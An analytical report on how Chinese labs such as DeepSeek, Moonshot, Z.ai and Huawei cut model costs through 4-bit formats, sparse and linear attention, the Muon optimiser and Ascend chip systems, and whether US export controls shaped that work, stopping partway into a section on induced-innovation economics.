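A 4-bit floating-point number can be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with either sign. With so few values, the numbers have to be scaled in small groups. The MXFP4 format, which comes from the microscaling work, has one scale for every 32 numbers, while NVIDIA explains that its NVFP4 format has one for every 16. Including the scales, each number takes 4.25 bits in MXFP4 and 4.5 in NVFP4. MXFP4's scales are always powers of two, so chips can apply them very quickly by shifting bits. But LMSYS (2025), a group that develops software for running models, warns that rounding a scale to a power of two adds error.

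In 2025, OpenAI used MXFP4 for the experts of gpt-oss, its open model with about 120 billion parameters, so the model fits on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The Chinese lab Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 Thinking to work with 4-bit integers, a method that LMSYS (2026) later reproduced in open software. DeepSeek followed in April 2026 with V4, which stores its experts in MXFP4.

V4's base models are in FP8 throughout. DeepSeek introduced 4-bit numbers only afterwards, during the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a base model into an assistant. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek's software rounds the experts' parameters to 4 bits at each step, so that training adapts the model to the rounding, while a 32-bit copy accumulates the small changes. The software converts the 4-bit numbers to FP8 for the calculations. This conversion loses no information, because FP8's two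 extra exponent bits can absorb the differences between the scales of neighbouring groups of numbers. DeepSeek could therefore keep using its FP8 training software.

On existing chips, multiplying a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one is no faster than multiplying two 8-bit ones. V4's 4-bit format saves memory, which reduces the time a chip spends reading parameters while it writes an answer. DeepSeek estimates that future hardware could make the multiplications a third more efficient. A later model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, also has 4-bit experts, according to *DeepInfer-Mac* (2026).

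OpenAI thus released a model with 4-bit experts before DeepSeek did, and *DeepSeek-V4* cites OpenAI on how much memory experts take up. American companies have also worked on training in 4 bits from the start. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026) cites two papers on the subject, from January and February 2025, and four members of Microsoft's FP8-LM team helped write the January paper. Nvidia has also used NVFP4 for pretraining.

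The controls more plausibly influenced attempts to get 4-bit savings out of older chips. Hopper chips have no 4-bit arithmetic, and the export rules keep Chinese buyers from getting Blackwell chips, which do. In *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) store activations and send tokens between experts in MXFP4 but calculate in FP8. They convert directly between the two formats, skipping the usual 16-bit step, and report large savings in memory and traffic with no harm to training. A lab that can buy Blackwell chips has little reason to write such software, though owners of the many Hopper chips still running outside China could use it too.

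## How do newer Chinese models cut the cost of long texts and of training?

Storing numbers in 4 bits reduces the computing resources a text needs by the same factor whatever its length, but the computation for attention grows faster than the text does. Each attention head compares every token with all the earlier ones, which takes about n²/2 comparisons for a text of n tokens. That is 50 million comparisons for 10,000 tokens and 500 billion for a million. A text 100 times as long needs 10,000 times as many comparisons, while the experts' computation grows only 100-fold.

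Long texts became common once reasoning models began writing long chains of thought and developers began using models as agents, which work through a task in many steps and keep the results of each step in their context. Some Chinese labs now have the model read only part of the earlier text, while others replace most of the KV cache with a fixed-size memory.

### Reading only some of the tokens

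DeepSeek's V3.2, which came out in an experimental version in September 2025, differs from its predecessor V3.1 in design only in how it handles attention. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company's report, calls the method DeepSeek Sparse Attention. Before the main attention runs, a small component called the indexer gives each earlier token s a score:

score(s) = Σⱼ wⱼ × ReLU(qⱼ · kₛ).

Here kₛ is a short key that the indexer stores for each token, qⱼ is the query of the indexer's head j, and wⱼ is that head's weight. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The main attention then uses only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens, which is one in 64 for a text of 131,072 tokens, the length DeepSeek used in this training.

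DeepSeek converted a finished model to this method. It first trained only the indexer, keeping the rest of the model frozen, on 2.1 billion tokens to predict how full attention would weight each token. It then trained the whole model with sparse attention on another 944 billion tokens. The resulting model performed about as well as V3.1 on standard benchmarks and scored four points higher on AA-LCR, an outside test of reasoning over long documents. According to DeepLearning.AI's *DeepSeek Cuts Inference Costs*, the model processed inputs of more than 7,000 tokens two to three times as fast.

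The indexer still has to score every earlier token for each new one, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length, as *IndexCache* (2026) points out. In very long texts, the indexer accounts for a large part of the total computation.

### V4's two kinds of layer

For V4, DeepSeek shortened the list that the indexer has to search. About half the layers use what *DeepSeek-V4* calls compressed sparse attention, which stores one merged cache entry for every four tokens. The indexer then picks which of these to read. Each merged entry is a weighted average over eight neighbouring tokens, so consecutive entries overlap by four tokens. The model learns to calculate the weights.

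The other layers use heavily compressed attention, which merges each group of 128 tokens into one entry and reads all the entries. This covers the whole text roughly, while the first type covers a few places in more detail. Both types also read the last 128 tokens uncompressed, since recent words usually matter most.

The table shows what each type does when V4-Pro, the larger version of V4, writes a token after a million others. It includes V3.2's method and full attention for comparison.

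| Layer type | Long-range entries stored | Entries the indexer scores | Entries attention reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 1,000,000 | – | 1,000,000 |
| V3.2, sparse | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,048 |
| V4, 4 to 1 | 250,000 | 250,000 | 1,024 + 128 |
| V4, 128 to 1 | 7,812 | – | 7,812 + 128 |

With V4-Pro's settings, scoring an entry takes 8,192 multiplications and reading one takes 131,072. For a text of one million tokens, the indexer in a 4-to-1 layer does about 2 billion multiplications to choose entries, and reading the chosen entries takes another 151 million. Reading all one million tokens would take 131 billion. The indexer saves no computation on texts of up to 4,096 tokens, because they produce at most 1,024 merged entries and the model reads them all.

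DeepSeek estimates that at one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's computation per token and 10% of its KV cache, even though V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token and V3.2 uses 37 billion. The smaller V4-Flash needs 10% of V3.2's computation and 7% of its cache. The layer settings and number formats in the report imply that V4-Pro's cache takes about 5 kilobytes per token, or 5 gigabytes for a million tokens. Eight-group attention with 16-bit numbers would need 250 gigabytes for the same text.

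In DeepSeek's tests on long texts of one million tokens, V4-Pro did better than one American model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, but worse than another, Claude Opus 4.6. On MRCR, which tests whether a model can find particular passages in a long conversation, V4-Pro scored 83.5, compared with 92.9 for Claude and 76.3 for Gemini. On questions about large document collections, V4-Pro scored 62.0, Claude 71.7 and Gemini 53.8. In a version of MRCR with eight similar passages, V4-Pro's accuracy was above 82% up to 256,000 tokens but fell to 59% at a million, according to *DeepSeek-V4*.

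In September 2026 DeepSeek changed the design again. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with a single type of compressed layer. Only four of its 40 layers create long-range cache entries, and the others reuse those entries or are limited to the last 128 tokens. The cache takes up 890 bytes per token, a quarter of V4-Flash's and 1/437 of the cache in DeepSeek's first model. Most of a prompt passes through only the lower 20 layers, which nearly halves the computation needed to process it. DeepSeek credits this idea to YOCO, a 2024 design from Microsoft Research and Tsinghua University.

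### Replacing the cache with a fixed memory

Ordinary attention needs the individual keys because the softmax function, which turns scores into weights, has to see all the scores together. Linear attention leaves softmax out. The model can then do the calculation in a different order:

Σⱼ (q · kⱼ) vⱼ = (Σⱼ vⱼ kⱼᵀ) q.

The sum in brackets on the right is a matrix, S, that doesn't depend on the query. The model can add each token to S as it arrives and then discard the token's key and value. If each key and value has 128 numbers, S contains 16,384 numbers per head, as many as the keys and values of 64 tokens. S stays that size however long the text gets, so each new token takes the same time to process.

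But thousands of tokens have to share this one matrix, and they blur together. Gated DeltaNet, by Songlin Yang of MIT with Jan Kautz and Ali Hatamizadeh of Nvidia, reduces the problem by letting old content fade and by correcting what S already contains:

S ← S′ + β (v − S′k) kᵀ.

S′ is the memory after fading, and S′k is the value it currently returns for key k. The model writes only the difference between the new value v and S′k, scaled by β. Moonshot refined the method in *Kimi Linear* (2025) by giving different parts of the memory different fading rates.

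Moonshot's test model had 48 billion parameters and three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer, which used MLA. Moonshot found that this ratio best balanced cost and accuracy, according to *KV Cache Optimization Strategies for Scalable and Efficient LLM Inference* (2026). Only a quarter of the layers have a cache that grows with the text, so the cache shrinks by 75%. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, the hybrid scored 51.0, compared with 47.2 for a version with MLA throughout and 47.9 for a Gated DeltaNet hybrid, according to *Kimi Linear*. *Exact Linear Attention* (2026) reports that at one million tokens, the hybrid took 1.84 milliseconds to write a token and the MLA version took 11.48.

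An outside test at a much smaller scale also favours the hybrid. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) trained models with 350 million parameters on 15 billion tokens each. With the same optimiser, the Kimi hybrid reached a loss of 2.273, compared with 2.349 for full attention. But the hybrid was about 11% slower to train, so its speed advantage depends on long texts.

Moonshot later used the method in Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model it released in July 2026. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists 69 layers with linear attention in K3 and 24 with full attention. Moonshot says K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's, but that figure includes gains from better data and a sparser mixture of experts, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*.

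Alibaba uses Gated DeltaNet layers in Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8. It also uses an indexer that works like DeepSeek's in a later version, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, according to *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026).

MiniMax instead returned to full attention with M2 in October 2025. Its earlier models used linear attention and could handle up to 4 million tokens. The company said that its large hybrid models did well on common benchmarks but were clearly weaker at multi-step reasoning, and that the software for linear attention was less mature. Returning to full attention increased memory traffic. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) measured how fast models produce cache data while reading a prompt of 32,000 tokens. MiniMax-M2.5 produced about 60 gigabits per second, thirteen times as much as MiMo-V2-Flash, a hybrid from Xiaomi.

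### Muon

Attention that takes less compute mostly helps with long texts, while the optimiser, which turns gradients into changes to the parameters, affects all training. Most labs have used AdamW, which sets the size of each parameter's change from that parameter's own past gradients. Muon, another optimiser, computes the changes for a whole matrix of parameters together.

A matrix of proposed changes usually pushes strongly in a few directions and weakly in many others. Muon brings them all to about the same strength, so that training doesn't neglect the weak ones. It scales the matrix so that no strength is above 1, and then repeatedly applies a formula that turns each strength x into

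3.4445x − 4.775x³ + 2.0315x⁵.

If two directions have strengths of 0.9 and 0.1, one step changes those strengths to 0.82 and 0.34, and a second changes them to 0.95 and 0.99. For V4, DeepSeek runs eight of these steps, then two with different coefficients to bring the strengths almost exactly to 1.

Muon also stores only one value per parameter, whereas AdamW stores two. In the 350-million-parameter tests, switching from AdamW to Muon lowered the final loss for every design, for example from 2.328 to 2.273 for the Kimi hybrid. Muon is difficult to use at large scale mainly because it needs the gradients of a whole matrix at once, while labs usually split them among many chips. DeepSeek wrote software that gives each chip complete matrices and spreads the work evenly.

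Keller Jordan, an American researcher, published Muon with colleagues in 2024. Moonshot then adapted it to large language models by adding weight decay, which keeps parameters from growing too large, and by rescaling the updates. *DeepSeek-V4* cites both Jordan's and Moonshot's work and uses Moonshot's changes. Muon therefore fails the test for an independent Chinese discovery, though Moonshot did much of the public work of scaling it up. Chinese labs have since refined it further. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* applies Muon separately to each attention head and notes that Z.ai's GLM-5 and Moonshot's K3 do the same.

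### Hyper-connections

In an ordinary model, each layer adds its output to a running list of numbers that passes from the first layer to the last. Hyper-connections, which researchers at ByteDance introduced, widen this into several parallel lists, or streams. V4 has four. If X is the set of streams and F is the layer's calculation, then

X ← B X + C F(A X).

A combines the streams into the layer's input, B mixes the streams with each other, and C distributes the layer's output among them. The model calculates all three for each token.

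DeepSeek found that training often became unstable with many such layers, because small increases multiply. If each of 61 layers enlarged the streams by 5%, they would end up about twenty times as large. DeepSeek's version, manifold-constrained hyper-connections, allows no negative numbers in B and makes each row and column add up to 1, so mixing can redistribute the streams without amplifying them. For example, if B keeps 70% of each of two streams in place and moves 30% to the other, values of 10 and 2 become 7.6 and 4.4, which still add up to 12. The software enforces the rule by rescaling the columns and rows in turn, twenty times.

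This technique doesn't save any of the resources that DeepSeek was short of. The extra streams take up memory and increase the traffic between pipeline stages, and even after optimisation they add 6.7% to the time of a paired forward and backward pass. A lab designing mainly around slow links would be unlikely to choose it. DeepSeek wanted a better model for nearly the same amount of computation, and it built on work by ByteDance, one of China's best-supplied labs.

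### Engram

V4 does not include Engram, a memory module that some accounts attribute to it. In V4's model card, DeepSeek (2026) lists three architectural changes: the hybrid attention, the constrained hyper-connections and Muon. *DeepSeek-V4* mentions work like Engram only as a future direction. V4.1-Flash is the first model in the V4 series to include Engram.

Engram stores information about short sequences of words in a large table, so the model can look it up instead of computing it. The software converts the last two, three or four tokens into positions in the table. The model then adjusts how much of the stored information it uses. V4.1-Flash has 196 billion parameters in these tables and 552 billion in the rest of the model.

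The positions depend only on the text, so the software can determine them before the calculation starts. It can keep the tables in the server's ordinary memory and fetch the entries in advance. At one byte per parameter, this frees 196 gigabytes of the fast memory on the chips, more than two H100s have. This helps a lab with few chips, but only when the model is answering users. During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek keeps the tables on the GPUs.

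### Running the same layers twice

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, announced its GLM-5.4 model on 23 November 2026. It has about 750 billion parameters, and the company says it is comparable in intelligence to models with two to three trillion. The model sends each token through a block of 28 layers twice. This looping adds calculation but no parameters. Z.ai continued training the base model of GLM-5 instead of starting from scratch, because looped models trained from the start tend to do worse than ordinary ones for the same amount of computing.

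Maier (2026), in *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice*, points out that Z.ai published no benchmark scores for GLM-5.4 itself. The evidence comes from a 30-billion-parameter model, which Z.ai trained with about 10% more computing to add the loop. Le Fil IA's *Z AI lance GLM-5.4* (2026) gives the results:

| Test | Without the loop | With the loop |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 19.2 | 30.4 |
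| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 47.6 | 56.3 |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 40.3 | 47.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge and reasoning) | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 50.2 | 53.5 |

These are large gains for 10% more computing, particularly in maths. But they don't show that a looped model can match one with three or four times as many parameters, since the test didn't include a larger model. The smallest of the five gains were in general knowledge and following instructions. A second pass can't add stored facts, so a looped model may trail a larger one most on questions that depend on them.

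The loop saves memory but requires more arithmetic, so it would suit a lab with H800s better than one with H20s, which have plenty of memory but are slow at arithmetic. The idea goes back to Google researchers' Universal Transformer of 2018. A second pass would normally double the cache for the repeated layers, but GLM-5.4 mostly reuses the entries from the first pass. *BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing* (2026), a paper by other researchers, addressed the same problem a month before Z.ai's announcement.

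### What US labs have published

American researchers had most of the basic ideas for handling long texts early. In OpenAI's Sparse Transformers (2019), each token reads a fixed pattern of earlier tokens. Google's Routing Transformers (2020) select tokens by their content, as DeepSeek's indexer does. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) lists both, along with many later variants. Nvidia's open Nemotron-3 models also mix linear and full attention, according to *KVBuffer* (2026). In V4, DeepSeek used a term from OpenAI and others that lets an attention head give almost no weight to any token.

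Much less is public about the leading closed models. Google's Gemini accepted prompts of a million tokens in 2024, two years before V4, but Google hasn't explained how it keeps the cost down. It may use something like DeepSeek's compression, or it may have enough chips to run a simpler method. Claude's higher scores at a million tokens fit either explanation. So although DeepSeek was the first to publish its particular combination of compression and selection, another lab may have found it earlier.

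### Scarcity and long texts

Sparse attention does better on the resource test than MLA. On an H20, reading only 2,048 tokens of a 100,000-token conversation cuts MLA's minimum attention time per new token from 11.5 milliseconds to about 0.24 milliseconds, plus the time for the indexer. The method came out after DeepSeek had H20s, so DeepSeek could have developed it in response to them. But DeepSeek estimated V3.2's costs on H800s, and sparse attention saves money on those too.

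DeepSeek says it wants to reduce the computing that long texts require, which is a problem for everyone. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes ordinary attention as an obstacle for open models in general, and the goal in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* is to make agents cheaper to run. *DeepSeek-V3.2* also states that open models get too little computing in training after pretraining, but it doesn't attribute this to export controls.

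Public information suggests that V4's attention, like MLA, may be a divergent discovery, while linear attention developed in parallel in both countries. The export controls don't explain either well, because DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax worked under the same rules at the same time but chose different methods. By late 2025, DeepSeek had chosen sparse attention, Moonshot linear attention, and MiniMax full attention, which requires the most compute of the three.

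## What changes when models are built for Huawei chips?

Most of the techniques described so far run on Nvidia chips, which American labs also use, so an American lab could have found any of them and can easily copy them. Huawei's Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative, have a different internal layout and different software, and a lab that can buy Nvidia chips has no reason to design a model for Ascend. If different hardware leads to different discoveries, they should appear in models built for Ascend chips.

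### The Ascend 910C

The Ascend 910C is the Huawei chip with the best public documentation. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes it as two identical dies, or pieces of silicon, in one package that share eight stacks of memory. Each die has 24 "cube" cores, which multiply matrices, and 48 "vector" cores, which do simpler operations on lists of numbers.

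The efficiency figures imply that the chip performs about 1,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That is three quarters of the speed of an H100 or H800, and five times that of an H20.

The 910C does 8-bit arithmetic in INT8 and doesn't support FP8. DeepSeek's R1 comes in FP8, so engineers at Huawei and the Chinese company SiliconFlow converted it to INT8 without retraining. They used a separate scale factor for each token's activations and for each output channel of the parameters. Outliers make INT8 less accurate because its values are evenly spaced, so before converting the model, the engineers also applied transformations that spread extreme values out without changing a layer's result. On 16 benchmarks, the converted model scored about the same as DeepSeek's own service, for example 90.8% against 91.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

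*Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), a report by Huawei's Pangu team on a model trained on Ascend chips, notes that the chips do arithmetic quickly relative to the speed of their memory and the links between them. Multi-head latent attention (MLA), which does extra arithmetic to reduce memory traffic, therefore suits them better than grouped-query attention.

Huawei's software, CANN, does the job that CUDA does for Nvidia chips. It connects to PyTorch, the usual tool for writing AI models, and Zuo and colleagues describe moving existing programs to it as almost frictionless. But *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, reports that when the institute's engineers began training DeepSeek's V4-Pro on 910Cs with openly available settings, they used only 11.67% of the chips' arithmetic speed.

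### 384 chips on one network

Huawei compensates for weaker chips by joining more of them. Its CloudMatrix384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs and 192 CPUs through the Unified Bus network. The system fills 16 racks, four of which hold only network switches. By the figures above, it does about as much 8-bit arithmetic as 292 H100s.

An Nvidia H800 cluster has fast links inside each server and much slower ones between servers. On Huawei's Unified Bus, bandwidth between servers is less than 3% lower than within a server, and the added delay is less than a microsecond. Zuo and colleagues tested R1 on 256 Huawei chips and compared the results with published figures for Nvidia hardware. The table shows how many tokens per second each chip handled when reading prompts of about 4,000 tokens and when writing answers.

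| System | Reading | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek on H800, live service | 4,026 | 1,850 |
| DeepSeek on H800, performance test | 7,839 | 2,325 |
| SGLang (open-source software) on H100 | 6,288 | 2,172 |
| CloudMatrix384 | 5,655 | 1,943 |

Each Ascend chip was 10% slower at reading than an H100 running SGLang, and 16% slower at writing than an H800 in DeepSeek's test. It was faster than DeepSeek's live service, but a service with real users is not closely comparable to a controlled test. Huawei's headline reading speed of 6,688 tokens per second is a projection that assumes a perfectly even load on the experts. SGLang and CloudMatrix384 both predict one token ahead when writing, and their writing speeds assume that 70% of those predictions are right.

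Zuo and colleagues emphasise that CloudMatrix384 processes more tokens per unit of arithmetic speed than the Nvidia systems. This comparison is useful for reading prompts, where arithmetic speed is often the limit. It is less useful for generating text, where memory bandwidth is usually the limit, because a chip with less arithmetic capacity will look more efficient simply because less of that capacity sits idle.

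### Splitting up a model when all links are fast

To generate answers, DeepSeek spreads R1 over 144 H800s in 18 servers. Each chip runs two routed experts and a copy of the shared expert, one after another. Huawei uses 160 chips, or 320 dies, and puts a single expert on each die, so each layer finishes sooner. Of these dies, 256 hold the routed experts, 32 hold extra copies of the busiest ones, and 32 hold copies of the shared expert. However, every token has to reach dies all over the system, so most of the links have to be fast to avoid delays.

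When transfers are this fast, the delay in starting them becomes a problem. Ascend chips normally hand data to a separate copying engine, which is slow to start. Huawei's engineers bypassed it by having the vector cores write directly into another chip's memory, much as DeepSeek had used some of the H800's calculating units for network traffic. They also reserved memory for all the data that could arrive. Each die can receive up to 96 tokens from each of 320 dies, at 7.5 kilobytes per token on the way to the experts and 14 on the way back, so the reserved memory comes to 645 megabytes per die.

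The network also changes where a conversation's KV cache can be stored. Zuo and colleagues estimate that a chip in an ordinary cluster can fetch data from its own server's main memory at about 256 gigabytes per second, but from another server's at only about 25. The software therefore tries to send a returning user's request to the server that still holds the cache, even if that server is busy. CloudMatrix384 pools the main memory of all its servers, so any free chip can handle the request.

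Training shows the same shift. *SLAI T-Rex* breaks down the time its chips spent on V4-Pro before most of the optimisation:

| Communication | Share of total time |
|---|---|
| Combining results and gradients (tensor and data parallelism) | 25.2% |
| Passing data between pipeline stages | 19.2% |
| Sending tokens to experts and back | 7.6% |

In Nvidia's tests of V3 on H100s, expert exchanges took 30 to 40% of each training step. The model and settings differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the institute's engineers also credit the fast network for the small share. DeepSeek's most elaborate engineering for the H800 was aimed at the time spent on these exchanges, which is minor on this machine.

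### Choosing a model's shape by simulation

Pangu Ultra MoE has 718 billion parameters and uses 39 billion for each token. Huawei trained it on about 6,000 chips and chose the model's dimensions to suit those chips. Training even a few models of this size for comparison would have been far too expensive, so the team wrote a simulator of the Ascend 910B, an earlier chip.

The simulator takes as input the chip's arithmetic speed, the bandwidth of its memory and links, and the layout of the cluster. For a given model, it estimates how long each operation and transfer takes, tries different ways of dividing the work, and predicts the total time. The team used it to compare about 10,000 combinations of depth, width and number of experts, and picked the one with the best overall speed in training and use.

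| | DeepSeek-V3 | Pangu Ultra MoE |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 61 | 61 |
| Numbers representing each token | 7,168 | 7,680 |
| Attention | MLA, 128 heads | MLA, 128 heads |
| Routed experts | 256 | 256 |
| Experts used per token | 8, plus 1 shared | 8, plus 1 shared |

The resulting design is nearly the same as DeepSeek-V3's, and a model with exactly V3's dimensions was also among the eight best in the simulator. The main difference is that the new model represents each token with a longer list of numbers. Widening a model this way adds more calculation than memory traffic, which suits a chip with spare computing capacity.

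However, Huawei had narrowed the search before it began. The team aimed for about 700 billion parameters, and all eight finalists used MLA with 128 heads, experts of the same width, and eight routed experts per token. Within those limits, Huawei could use simulation to adapt DeepSeek's design to the Ascend, but couldn't have found a completely different one.

The simulator was also only moderately accurate. It predicted 15.49 seconds for a training step that took 17.20, an error of about 10%, while some of the predicted differences between models were as small as 4%. Huawei argues that the ranking still holds because the simulator overestimates every model's speed to a similar degree.

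The 910B cluster had fast links only within servers, and Huawei's solutions for it resemble DeepSeek's. As in V3, much of the distribution of tokens happens over the faster links inside each server. With Huawei's settings, each token crosses between servers three times instead of up to eight. Like DualPipe, Huawei's method overlaps calculation with communication, but it doesn't store the parameters twice. Unlike DeepSeek, Huawei kept tensor parallelism, splitting the layers other than the experts across eight chips.

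These and other changes raised utilization, the share of the chips' maximum arithmetic speed that training uses, from 18.9% to 30.0%. One of the larger gains came from fixing a bottleneck in the ordinary processors, which had been issuing instructions too slowly to keep the Ascends busy. DeepSeek's figures for V3 correspond to a utilization of 39 to 44%, measured against the H800's maximum 16-bit speed, though V3 did most of its multiplication in 8 bits.

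The finished model was about as good as R1. It scored 81.3% on AIME 2024 to R1's 79.8%, and 64.3% on the programming test LiveCodeBench to R1's 65.9%. Ascend chips could therefore train a model of R1's quality by May 2025, a few months after R1 came out.

### One expert from each group

Huawei's smaller Pangu Pro MoE differs more from DeepSeek's models. It has 72 billion parameters and uses 16 billion for each token. Huawei also used simulation to shape its design, in this case so that it would answer users quickly. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) reports that Huawei trained the model on 13 trillion tokens with about 4,000 Ascend chips.

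The report focuses on uneven load. If experts are on different chips and the router can pick any of them, some chips receive many tokens and others few, and the rest must wait for the busiest. The team simulated 16 tokens, each going to 8 of 64 experts spread across eight chips, and found that the load was almost never even.

Pangu Pro MoE divides its 64 experts into eight groups, one per chip, and the router must pick the best expert from each group. Each chip therefore runs exactly one expert for every token. This limits the router to 16.8 million possible combinations of experts, compared with about 4.4 billion if it could pick any 8 of the 64. If a token's two best experts are in the same group, the model can use only one of them.

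DeepSeek also put V3's experts into groups, but did so to limit how many servers each token reaches. Huawei's rule sends every token to every group, which increases traffic but keeps the load even.

Pangu Pro MoE generates 1,148 tokens per second per card, or 1,528 with speculative decoding. The Pangu team reports that it outperforms Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and other open models, but those models differ from it in much more than routing, so the comparison can't isolate how grouping affects quality. Huawei hadn't settled on grouping, either. For Pangu Ultra MoE, published the same month, it instead balanced the load by moving busy experts to other chips during training.

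### What DeepSeek has done on Ascend

Before V4, DeepSeek reportedly tried to train a model on Huawei chips and went back to Nvidia. 4o4-ai's summary of an article in The Register lists problems with chip quality, slow links and immature software. This account is second-hand, and the complaint about links may refer to older clusters, because slow links would be surprising on a CloudMatrix384.

When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, several outlets reported that it had trained the model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Tom's Hardware wrote that V4 avoided Nvidia's supply chain "entirely", and Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek itself said it had used Ascend chips for training.

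DeepSeek's own documents don't confirm this. *DeepSeek-V4* mentions Huawei's Ascend chips when describing software that overlaps calculation with expert exchanges. DeepSeek validated the software on both Nvidia and Huawei chips but published only the Nvidia version at the time. The report also describes its training programs in terms of Nvidia's hardware and tools, and the model card names no training chips.

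Huawei said that its chips had done part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller version of V4, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, which cites Reuters. That is a narrower claim than the one in the headlines. DeepSeek didn't say whether it had also used Nvidia chips. An unnamed US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained V4 on Nvidia's most advanced chips, but it is unclear how the official knew. The evidence supports, at most, the claim that Huawei's Ascend chips did some of the work on V4-Flash.

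Engineers have since used Huawei's chips for later stages of training. The Shenzhen project continued training the finished V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs to specialise it in planning and scheduling problems, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. The engineers raised the chips' utilization from 11.67% to 34.22% by changing how they divided the model and rewriting the slowest programs, partly with an AI agent. Such post-training takes far less computing than training a model from scratch. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, reports that Chinese chips work well for running models but are still less suited to training.

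The same project found that V4's sparse attention is poorly suited to the 910C. The chip's cube cores multiply 16-by-16 blocks of numbers and work best on regular data. Sparse attention has to collect scattered cache entries, so the chip spends most of its time moving small pieces of data while its calculating units sit idle. These operations took up about a quarter of the time not spent on communication, more than the main matrix multiplications. If DeepSeek had designed V4 mainly for this chip, it would probably have chosen a different kind of attention, though it may have had later Ascend models in mind.

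DeepSeek now uses Huawei's Ascend chips in its regular service. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that the company has released the code it uses to run V4.1-Flash on them. DeepSeek also reportedly plans to train its next model, V5, mainly on the newer Ascend 950 (Li, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, 2026).

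### Did different chips lead to different methods?

These methods do well on the resource test because the width of Pangu Ultra MoE and the one-expert-per-die layout fit the strengths and weaknesses of particular machines more closely than GRPO or FP8 fit those of the H800.

The stated reasons for these designs have more to do with hardware than with export controls. The Pangu reports say that Huawei wanted models that run efficiently on its chips, which a company that sells chips would want under any trade policy. Google also develops its models on chips it designs. Zuo and colleagues attribute CloudMatrix384 to the growing demands of large models, and add that its initial design predates the spread of mixture-of-experts models. All of this came out after the October 2022 export controls, but systems like this take years to develop, so the dates are weak evidence of whether the controls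 prompted the work.

The controls better explain why DeepSeek, which doesn't sell chips, is putting so much work into Huawei's Ascend chips. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes an exchange in which DeepSeek gets computing power it can't buy elsewhere, and Huawei gets to show that its chips work for a leading lab.

The evidence that building for Huawei chips led to different discoveries is mixed. Huawei and Nvidia both use fast links to speed up exchanges between a model's experts, Nvidia in its 72-chip GB200 racks and Huawei in systems with more, weaker chips. That looks like parallel discovery. Grouped routing is a better candidate for a divergent discovery, but it doesn't depend on Huawei's Ascend chips. Any lab that spreads experts over several chips faces the same uneven loads and could use the same rule.

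Other parts of this work would transfer too. A lab could write a simulator for any chip, and the INT8 conversion would help on other hardware without FP8. But the programs that control the Ascend's cores are useless on other chips, and much of the effort that raised utilization went into them.

DeepSeek is trying to reduce that effort by writing many of its kernels in TileLang, a programming language that hides some of the chip's details. On 30 September 2026, it released Ascend support for TileLang, along with Ascend versions of DeepEP and several of its other libraries, according to Shan and Patel. If these work well, DeepSeek can use the same model design on both kinds of chip and handle most of the differences in lower-level software.

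## Did export controls change what Chinese researchers work on?

Software for Huawei's chips is the clearest case of work that Chinese engineers probably wouldn't have done if they could still buy any Nvidia chip. It is harder to say whether the controls redirected Chinese AI research more widely, because a handful of companies produced most of the techniques described so far, and each had its own reasons for developing them. Economists have long studied how shortages redirect invention, and their work helps show when to expect such an effect and what evidence is needed to prove it.

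### When a shortage steers invention

The economist John Hicks argued in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that when one input to production becomes more expensive relative to others, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Higher wages, for example, make labour-saving machines more valuable. By the same reasoning, a shortage of chips should lead researchers to methods that need less computing.

A model that the economist Daron Acemoglu published in 2002 shows that a shortage can also have the opposite effect. In the model, inventors design machines for use with one of two inputs. Hanlon (2014), in *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, gives the value of a design for input i as

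Vᵢ = β × pᵢ^(1/α) × Zᵢ ÷ r.

Here pᵢ is the price of the goods made with the input, Zᵢ is the amount of the input available, r is the interest rate, and α and β are constants. When an input becomes scarce, goods made with it become more expensive, so designs for that input become more valuable. But there is also less of the input to use the designs on, which lowers their value.

The outcome depends on how easily producers can replace one input with the other, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ. In the long run, the model implies that

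N₁ ÷ N₂ is proportional to (Z₁ ÷ Z₂)^(σ − 1),

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of designs available for the two inputs. Suppose the supply of input 1 halves. If σ is 0.5, input 1 ends up with 41% more designs relative to input 2. If σ is 2, it ends up with half as many.

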